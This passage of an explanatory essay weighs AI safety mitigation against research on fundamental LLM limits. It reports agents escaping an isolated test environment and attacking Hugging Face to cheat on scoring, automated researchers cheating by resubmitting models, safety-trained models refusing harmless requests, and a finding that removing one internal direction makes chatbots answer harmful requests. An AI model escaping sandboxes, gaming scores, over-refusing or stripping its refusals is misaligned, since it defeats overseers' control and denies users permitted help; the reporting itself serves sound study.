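If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, such a model can't solve all systems of linear equations or always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, however much data it is trained on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to models that calculate with far greater precision than is practical.

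However, the proof concerns exact answers to arbitrarily long problems. A transformer could still solve every problem below a certain length, possibly including all those users give it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel processing makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text, so an architecture without these limits might be slower to train.

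### How written steps get round the limit

Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, eases this limit because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including the steps it has written.

To give the final order of five cups at once after a long list of swaps, a transformer must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of stages. If it instead writes the new order after each swap, it needs only the latest order and the next swap to continue. The written text acts as a running memory, which a recurrent network has built in.

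*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calculates how much a transformer gains from these steps. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more, and still not the one-way street problem |
| In proportion to n | Problems that require tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
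| In proportion to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n |

To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. At each step it must find what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape, which could be anywhere in the earlier text. It can do this by representing each place x as

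φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2).

The dot product of φ(q) and φ(k) is 1 only when q and k are the same position. Attention can use this to find the right earlier token, so the transformer can use its own text as the tape.

The proof needs a slightly modified transformer and an idealised form of attention. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But other researchers have obtained similar results with different assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result in which a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision uses written steps to solve problems that would otherwise require many more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

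The remaining limit is therefore the amount of computation required. A transformer can solve the one-way street problem in a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, so an input of 1,000 tokens could take around a million steps. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large transformer that many times is probably impractical. A hybrid architecture that tracks state internally might solve some of these problems with far fewer written steps, which is still a good reason to study new designs.

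Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly found one. The TC⁰ limit probably didn't cause V3's errors, since the word is so short. LLMs receive words in fragments such as "EEP", which makes individual letters hard to count. But writing out the steps again overcame the obstacle without a new architecture.

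### Patch or cure?

Patching can be enough for hallucinations about arbitrary facts if people accept "I don't know" as an answer. The model still lacks the fact, but it no longer misleads anyone about it. This solves the problem for someone who can look the answer up elsewhere, but it works poorly when someone needs the model to write a complete biography.

Training and filtering make prompt injection succeed less often, but the remaining risk may be unacceptable when an LLM controls important tools. CaMeL can remove much of that risk from tasks that a program can plan in advance. An assistant that must decide what to do from the documents it reads will still need tight limits on its access. This conclusion could change, because the case for calling prompt injection incurable rests on how current LLMs process text, and David C does not prove that a model could never learn to separate instructions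 from data reliably.

Multi-step reasoning does not fit neatly into the division between patch and cure. Having the model write out its steps leaves the transformer in place, as a patch would, but removes the condition that made the limit apply. It also changes how the whole system works, since the model now carries out a long calculation one step at a time. Counting only new architectures as fundamental progress would exclude this advance, even though it overcame one of the clearest limits proved for transformers.

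## Does safety work advance fundamental research or slow it?

Safety work can help or slow research on the limits of LLMs even when it takes no people or chips from that research. It may help by producing methods or findings that other researchers use. It may slow them by weakening the models they study, or by making existing designs so profitable that fewer people look for new ones.

### What RLHF did for language models

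Researchers developed RLHF partly because nobody could write down exactly how a safe AI should behave. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, which trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to behave in ways the network rated highly. People needed about five hours to make 5,000 choices.

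In 2022 OpenAI used the same idea, together with example answers written by people, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison measured how well each model did what users asked, so it doesn't show that the smaller model knew more or reasoned better. RLHF had made an existing design much more useful, but that doesn't mean it had removed any of the design's limits.

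ChatGPT followed later that year. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online post by someone who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF. Readers of the post disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. One guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities by as much as an extra $10 billion of research would have, mostly thanks to RLHF. Another doubted that RLHF depended on safety researchers, because the team that built ChatGPT would probably have used it or something equally good anyway.

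If RLHF, which came out of safety research, caused much of the commercial boom in LLMs, then safety research contributed to the shortage of research on alternatives without competing for the same jobs. But papers on LLM limitations also multiplied during the boom, so RLHF may have increased research on those limitations while reducing research on replacements for LLMs.

### From interpretability to a new design

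Interpretability connects safety to fundamental research more directly. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a chatbot refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its internal numbers. Removing that direction made the models they tested answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that such findings come from particular models and attacks. They don't show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

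Knowing how refusal works helps developers strengthen it, but doesn't show them how to build a better kind of model. Other interpretability research has helped with that in at least one case. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If a story has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head helps the model write "Potter" after the next "Harry". Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues then tested whether state space models, which are related to recurrent networks, could do the same. Existing ones did poorly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, that could store a word and compare it with later ones.

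Interpretability gave Fu and Dao a test that a new design had to pass, but they still had to invent the design. They might have found the weakness anyway, because researchers had been testing neural networks' recall for years. This case shows that interpretability can help people who want to replace the transformer, but not how often it does.

Interpretability can also help explain what safety training does to a model. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews the shallow alignment hypothesis that some training after pretraining more readily changes how a model responds than what it knows or how it reasons. In several experiments, models reasoned less well after safety training than before, so the hypothesis can't be true of all safety training.

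### What safety training costs a model

When safety training makes a model less capable, researchers call the loss an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The best remedy they tried was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, but a small loss remained.

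In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training weakens the reasoning of models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long passages of reasoning. They then gave the model three reasoning tests and 1,000 new harmful questions.

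| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 87.4% | 51.5% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal instead | 13.3% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but it solved only 4 of the 30 problems in AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 12 before. It also did worse than it had before its reasoning training. Part of this loss may have little to do with safety, because the examples taught the model to write the same few words of reasoning every time. Harmless examples with equally short reasoning might have done similar damage.

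The loss of accuracy also varied between models. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by only one percentage point. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what the tested model already wrote. But the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

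Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have removed the tax. They train a model on safety and reasoning examples together. At each step, they calculate the change to the parameters that would most improve safety, s, and the one that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, they remove the part of s that works against r:

s′ = s − [min(0, s·r) / (r·r)] r.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). The dot product s·r is −2, which is negative, so the changes conflict. The formula gives s′ = (3, 0), which keeps the change to the first parameter and drops the change to the second, which would have harmed reasoning. The protection is only approximate because it assumes each step is small.

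The table shows averages before and after this training. The general score covers five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | General score before | General score after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 65.80 | 94.28 |

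These changes in general ability are far smaller than the losses Huang and colleagues found. The largest model's gain depends on one extra correct answer on AIME. Without it, the average would have fallen to 73.17, slightly below where it started. A 671-billion-parameter version, which Sun and colleagues tested less fully, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Safety training also made the 7-billion-parameter model too cautious. It refused 47.67% of the harmless requests in three tests, up from 4.67% before the training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.33%. Such tests use requests that look dangerous, so the model would probably refuse ordinary questions much less often.

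*A Comprehensive Survey* defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Sun and colleagues' results make that inevitability hard to defend for reasoning, although their model had a different problem, refusing harmless requests. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

### A cost to models or to research?

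The safety tax harms users and developers, but a model that solves fewer mathematics problems doesn't prevent anyone from studying why LLMs fail. The tax harms that research only if it makes the research harder.

Safety training could slow fundamental research by misleading people about where a limit comes from. A researcher who tested only the DirectRefusal version of s1.1-32B might blame the transformer architecture for its solving just 4 of 30 AIME problems, although the same architecture solved 12 before safety training. She can compare the two versions because the model is openly available, but she can usually access only the finished version of a commercial chatbot, so she can't separate the limits of its design from the effects of later training. A company could fix this by giving researchers access to an earlier version, though that version would also be more likely to help with something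 dangerous.

Work on reducing the safety tax also takes researchers' time, but it can teach them something about how LLMs learn, such as when training for one ability damages another. This work counts as fundamental research if the researchers explain the damage rather than only prevent it.

Progress on reasoning can also create more work for safety researchers. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training the model to reason raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Written reasoning helps transformers get around one of their clearest limits, but it also gave developers a new harm to reduce. Growth in mitigation may therefore partly result from fundamental progress. If so, a count showing that both had risen would be weak evidence about whether mitigation had helped or harmed other research.

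### When a safety score measures general ability

Some work that looks like safety research may be research on making models more capable. *Safetywashing* tested this by comparing 26 chat models on safety benchmarks and on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The researchers first used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 ordinary scores that varied most between models. This one combination explained about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of general capability:

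capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

z₁ is the model's score on the first benchmark, adjusted so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model was always safer, and −100% means it was always less safe.

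| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
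| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table were at least as closely correlated with general capability as ordinary benchmarks were with each other. The paper concludes that this correlation is a problem for around half of safety benchmarks. A developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

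*Safetywashing* includes GPQA among its safety benchmarks because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Huang and colleagues use it to measure reasoning. If a model's GPQA score fell after safety training, the drop could be interpreted as a loss of safety or as a loss of reasoning ability caused by making the model safer, depending on how the benchmark is labeled.

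A small difference in how researchers measure something can also decide whether it tracks capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of being right at each level of confidence. A lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09. The second model scores better only because it knows more. A measure that uses the calibration error alone had a correlation of just 20.1% with accuracy.

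These correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show how a particular safety method changes a model. A method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even if more capable models usually score higher on TruthfulQA. The sample was also small, with 26 models, some from the same families.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they used in their main analysis. Model rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, although the correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In refusal tests, however, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests measured something that general capability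 did not explain.

Researchers also found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to their results on other bias benchmarks.

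Desai and colleagues warn that a weak correlation between two safety benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several problems. A benchmark's scoring method can also affect its rankings more than its subject does. Benchmarks that use an LLM as a judge tended to produce similar rankings even when they tested different things.

Other reviews describe further weaknesses in safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks reviewed used only single exchanges with a model, and just 38% took their definitions from an established framework, regulation or social standard. Tests of agents may not be much better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 models in which four agent-safety benchmarks showed little agreement.

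Misleading labels make it harder to tell how much other research safety work has displaced. *Safetywashing* suggests that some papers count as safety research mainly because a safety team wrote them, and that researchers may describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. Money meant for mitigation could then pay for general research on LLMs, including their limits. Counting safety papers or grants would therefore overstate the effort spent on mitigation and how much research it could have displaced.

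### Safety programmes that want a different kind of AI

Some safety programmes aim to replace current systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate the risk that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that risk was too high.

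ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme initially aimed to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Researchers would describe the system's surroundings in a mathematical model, state precisely which outcomes were acceptable, and require a proof that the AI's actions would stay within those limits. ARIA originally set aside £59 million for the programme, almost as much as the full funding for SOFAIR and BOLD, Britain's two new laboratories for fundamental AI research.

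If either programme produces a new way of building AI, safety funding will have paid for fundamental research. But both could also leave LLMs unchanged. A proof checker might wrap an existing model, much as the CaMeL system does to protect against prompt injection, and Scientist AI might mainly serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Either would then be mitigation, although the mathematics behind it could still be new.

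### The same dispute inside safety research

Some safety researchers say that theoretical research in their own field is being crowded out. In online discussions, they argue that companies are recruiting safety researchers to work on products. They say this work is absorbing and becomes more important as the products become more powerful, so fewer people are left to study questions such as whether an AI that always accepts human correction is the right goal.

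A related criticism is that companies should pay for testing and monitoring their own products. They need to do this work to sell those products, so they would probably do much of it without charitable funding. A foundation that pays for it may only be saving a company money, while theory, which few companies need, goes unfunded. The critics offer examples and personal impressions, but no count of people who left theory. Silva found that papers on agent foundations barely increased while the rest of safety research grew rapidly. This fits the criticism, but it could also mean that few people wanted to do such work in the first place.

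*Safetywashing* defends the opposite view, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing safety research and that measurement should replace it. The paper gives plausible arguments on both sides of several questions and shows that they predicted the results poorly. For example, ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while the correlation for jailbreaks was negative, even though people can argue that any test in which an adversary tries to fool a model measures something separate from capability.

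This is good evidence against using theory to predict what a benchmark will measure, but weaker evidence against theory in general, because many theoretical questions concern systems that nobody can test yet. The paper accepts that speculation can help people notice possible dangers. Its results also show a danger of relying on measurement, since researchers could work for years to improve a safety score that would have risen anyway as models grew.

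The paper recommends that safety researchers leave problems that larger models will probably solve and concentrate on those that will remain or get worse. This would bring the two sides closer together, because a problem that larger models won't solve is close to the definition of a fundamental limitation. A safety researcher might, for example, study why models become more sycophantic as they become more capable, which is much the same work as studying the limits of LLMs.

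### Automated alignment researchers

Mitigation may soon need fewer people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and prompt injection. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and continued until the results stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

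A separate program scored each trained model on several benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions. On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had not tried to optimise for. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models.

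Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result benefited from luck as the best of roughly 150 attempts.

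An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips used to train the small models. Each person received $150 an hour, so a single human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a test of all ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training. It needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

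The agents did best at work that resembled existing research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on an earlier paper. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported as successful.

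Automation could ease competition for researchers if companies let agents do routine mitigation and moved some of their safety researchers to harder questions. But companies could instead move them to products or spend the savings on more mitigation. Agents also need a clear score to improve, and research on limits often doesn't provide one, though mitigation often does. A benchmark can measure a drop in sycophancy but can't easily test an explanation of why it arises. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to judge, or to dangers that nobody has built a test for yet.

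Computing power may also become a tighter constraint. At half an hour each, the 1,601 attempts would have taken about 800 chip-hours of training, or 0.04% of the yearly allowance that EPSRC guaranteed the original British laboratory. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and testing a method against those failures would take far more computing time. Mitigation could eventually need fewer researchers but compete more for the chips needed to test new designs.

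## Which should come first, mitigation or fundamental limits?

A funder with one grant left may have to choose between a project that reduces a harm now and one that might remove its cause later. The better choice depends mostly on how much patches can reduce the harm and how soon, if ever, a better design will arrive. People who disagree about priorities usually disagree about one of these.

### The case for mitigation

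Roughly 1.5 billion of the world's about 8.3 billion people already use generative AI, based on an estimate cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that 6.8 billion don't. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in a million each year, that would be 1,500 people.

Some of the alleged harms are grave, and an architecture that arrives in ten years will not help people who use language models now. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Seven more lawsuits with similar allegations followed that November. OpenAI said that its model responded safely in almost all such conversations, but Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, points out that even a small failure rate leads to deaths when millions of vulnerable people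 use a system.

However, urgent harms don't always require more research. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone didn't prevent them. When a company already has a remedy and doesn't use it, regulation may do more good than more research funding.

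Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for putting mitigation first. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it. Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing. Developers can improve isolation and monitoring within weeks, but nobody knows which architecture, if any, would stop an agent from trying to cheat.

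People who favour research on limits can cite the same incident, because the isolated environment was itself a safeguard and it failed. But the incident is weak evidence for replacing the transformer, because the agents were trying to get a good score, and a different architecture trained to do that might behave the same way. It is a better argument for studying how training produces such behaviour, which could lead to a patch or to a deeper change in how developers build AI.

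Experts also expect mitigation to reduce a wide range of risks soon. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective mitigation, only five stayed above 10%. A new architecture would have to be invented, tested at full scale and widely adopted to make a similar difference by 2030.

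These are judgements about events that have never happened, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The experts must also have had more in mind than technical work on models, since their list included unemployment and the concentration of power. Both were among the five risks that stayed above 10%, along with environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Research on the limits of LLMs doesn't offer an obvious solution to these five risks either, and a more capable design could make several of them worse.

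### Would a replacement be safer?

Research on alternatives may not produce a usable design, and a new design could be dangerous in unfamiliar ways. Developers have years of experience with how LLMs fail. They can also read the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, although those steps may not fully reflect how it reached the answer. A hybrid that tracks state internally might write fewer steps, which would leave monitors less to read. Developers would then have to start mitigation again on a system they understood less well.

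However, some proposed replacements have safety as their main purpose. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, is meant to make predictions without having goals of its own. The risk of a new design is therefore a reason to choose carefully among alternatives, and to study their safety while they are still small, more than a reason to avoid them all.

It is also hard to predict which limits will matter. Carlini spent most of a decade on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. In the standard demonstration, a few invisible changes to a photograph of a cat make a model label it guacamole. He thinks researchers learned a lot from this work, but that people didn't need to worry much about the specific problem. A funder who had put research on that weakness first would have missed most of the harms he now lists.

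But what researchers learn about one limit can be useful elsewhere, so the earlier research shouldn't be judged only by whether people still care about the original problem. Carlini, for example, now works partly on preventing jailbreaks, which also rely on specially designed inputs.

### How long do supposed limits last?

People have often pointed to a task that LLMs did badly as evidence of a deep limitation, only for later models to do it well. This is a reason to spend less on replacing LLMs, because further progress may remove the problem anyway. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems.

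| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 55% (2024) | 92% (November 2025) |
| CyberGym, finding software flaws | About 13% (2025) | 66% with 30 attempts (November 2025) |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test. The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the original had 50 problems and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, later corrected it and reduced it to 43. Those changes are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points. The last two rows are from Carlini, who notes that the error rate on GPQA fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

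Suppose a funder had decided in May 2025 to pay for a new architecture because LLMs couldn't solve ARC-AGI-2. By OpenAI's figures, LLMs could solve almost all of it 16 months later, before most research programmes would have hired a team and built a working system.

But a high score doesn't show that a model has no related weakness. Carlini doubts that GPQA measures "graduate-level" ability in general, because it contains only English-language questions on biology, physics and chemistry. People also wrote the questions to be hard for other people, which may not make them hard for an LLM. These scores can't disprove theorems about transformers either, since the theorems concern problems of any length and every test has a fixed length.

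Reliability is a particular concern in tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The CyberGym score raises a similar concern, because an attacker can make 30 attempts and needs only one to work, whereas someone who asks an agent to update a company's database needs it to work the first time. Carlini mentions coding agents that deleted such databases by mistake. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents as reliable enough to answer emails and edit documents, but still prone to errors.

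Tests made of separate questions also reveal little about continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills. A model could answer every question in FrontierMath and still repeat a mistake next month that a user corrected today. The same is true of memory over long projects. Developers can give a model notes from earlier sessions, but a short test won't show whether the model finds the right note at the right time.

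The scores may have risen because leading models now reason at length in writing, which changes what a transformer can compute. If that is how they overcame a supposed limit, the improvement came partly from research into how models reason, and a funder can't assume that the next limit will disappear without such research.

Critics and supporters of LLMs could make benchmarks more informative by saying beforehand what result would change their minds. Carlini writes conditional statements like this for himself. A critic could, for example, predict that no transformer will complete a month-long project without human correction before 2028, and agree to support less research on alternatives if one does. A supporter could predict that one will, and agree to support more of that research if none does. Without such predictions, critics can respond to a good result by pointing to a new weakness,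 and supporters can respond to a bad one by saying that the next model will fix it.

### The case for research on limits

Developers have to redo many patches for each new model. They repeat safety training, look for new jailbreaks and check that old fixes still work. Suppose this costs £5 million per model and companies release 20 major models a year. Over ten years, they would spend £1 billion. Research that cost £300 million would save £200 million overall if it halved that spending from the first year.

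However, some patches remain useful after the models they protect are replaced. CaMeL surrounds an LLM with ordinary software, so a developer can replace the LLM and keep much of the protection. Patching may also require less human effort as AI agents take over routine work, which they did in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers. A new architecture would also need testing, probably more at first.

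A better argument for research on limits is that one cause can produce many harms. If a model could reliably separate instructions from data, prompt injection would stop being a danger in email assistants, web browsers and coding agents at once. Developers wouldn't have to foresee every way an attacker might hide an instruction. Removing a cause can also prevent harms that nobody has thought of, which patches tend to miss.

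The strength of this argument depends on how much harm comes from such causes. Carlini concentrates on harms that occur because LLMs work well. For instance, governments can use them to watch whole populations, and criminals can use them to search a victim's files for blackmail material. He says his talk would stay mostly the same if the world switched from LLMs to something else.

AI researchers seem to share many of these concerns. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, 83% said the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 46% said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. A model that never hallucinated could still write convincing lies on request. Preventing that requires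 mitigation or law, whatever the model's architecture.

Supporters of fundamental research also say that public money should fund work that companies won't. Companies have good commercial reasons to patch their models. Business polls and scientific research cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggest that safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to AI adoption. A company that reduces hallucinations can expect more customers. It gains much less from exploring a design that may fail, or that competitors may copy if it works.

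Pressure to keep up with competitors can also interrupt research unrelated to chatbots. Carlini quotes a passage from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* about the Chinese company Baidu, where staff working on AI for drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips so the company could build its answer to ChatGPT. The chips went to an LLM rather than to safety work, but the example shows how quickly a company can set aside research whose benefits are far off.

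Yet companies also have commercial reasons to look for more capable designs. A company whose model learned from a tenth of the data, or ran on a tenth of the chips, would have a huge advantage over its competitors. Investors have put large sums into companies that hope to find such designs. So the argument for public funding is fairly weak for architectures that promise a better product, but much stronger for proofs and explanations, because a theorem about what no LLM can do is useful to everyone and hard to sell.

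The argument also assumes that companies will patch enough without public help. They did not prevent the incidents that researchers foresaw, and they have little reason to pay to reduce harms to people who aren't their customers, such as fraud victims. Parts of both fields may need public money.

### What researchers say about priorities

In several AI Impacts surveys, most researchers said that safety research should have more priority than it had at the time. The median answer was "more" in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and *2022 ai expert survey results*, a summary on an online forum, reports that 69% chose "more" or "much more". DailyAI gives about 70% for the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes broad agreement that year on giving more priority to research that minimises risks from AI.

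AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68% in favour.

| Survey | Respondents in the whole survey | Want more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|
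| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 47% or 49%, depending on the source |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019 | – | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | About 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys were identical, so the rise after 2016 is probably real. The change from 69% to 72% is small enough to be chance, even if everyone in both surveys answered the question. AI Impacts also gave many questions to only some participants, which makes small changes less certain still.

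Support for more safety research has been stable since 2022, even though respondents were comparing it with its current level, which was rising fast by Silva's count. If researchers had thought that safety research needed only a modest increase, support should have fallen as the field grew. The stability suggests that they wanted a larger increase, although they may also have become more worried as AI became more capable.

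None of this shows that researchers would put mitigation ahead of fundamental limits. The surveys asked whether safety should have more priority without saying what should have less. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also defined safety broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operators intend. A new architecture that hallucinated less would fit that definition, so someone who wanted more money for such a design and less for filters could have answered that safety should have more priority.

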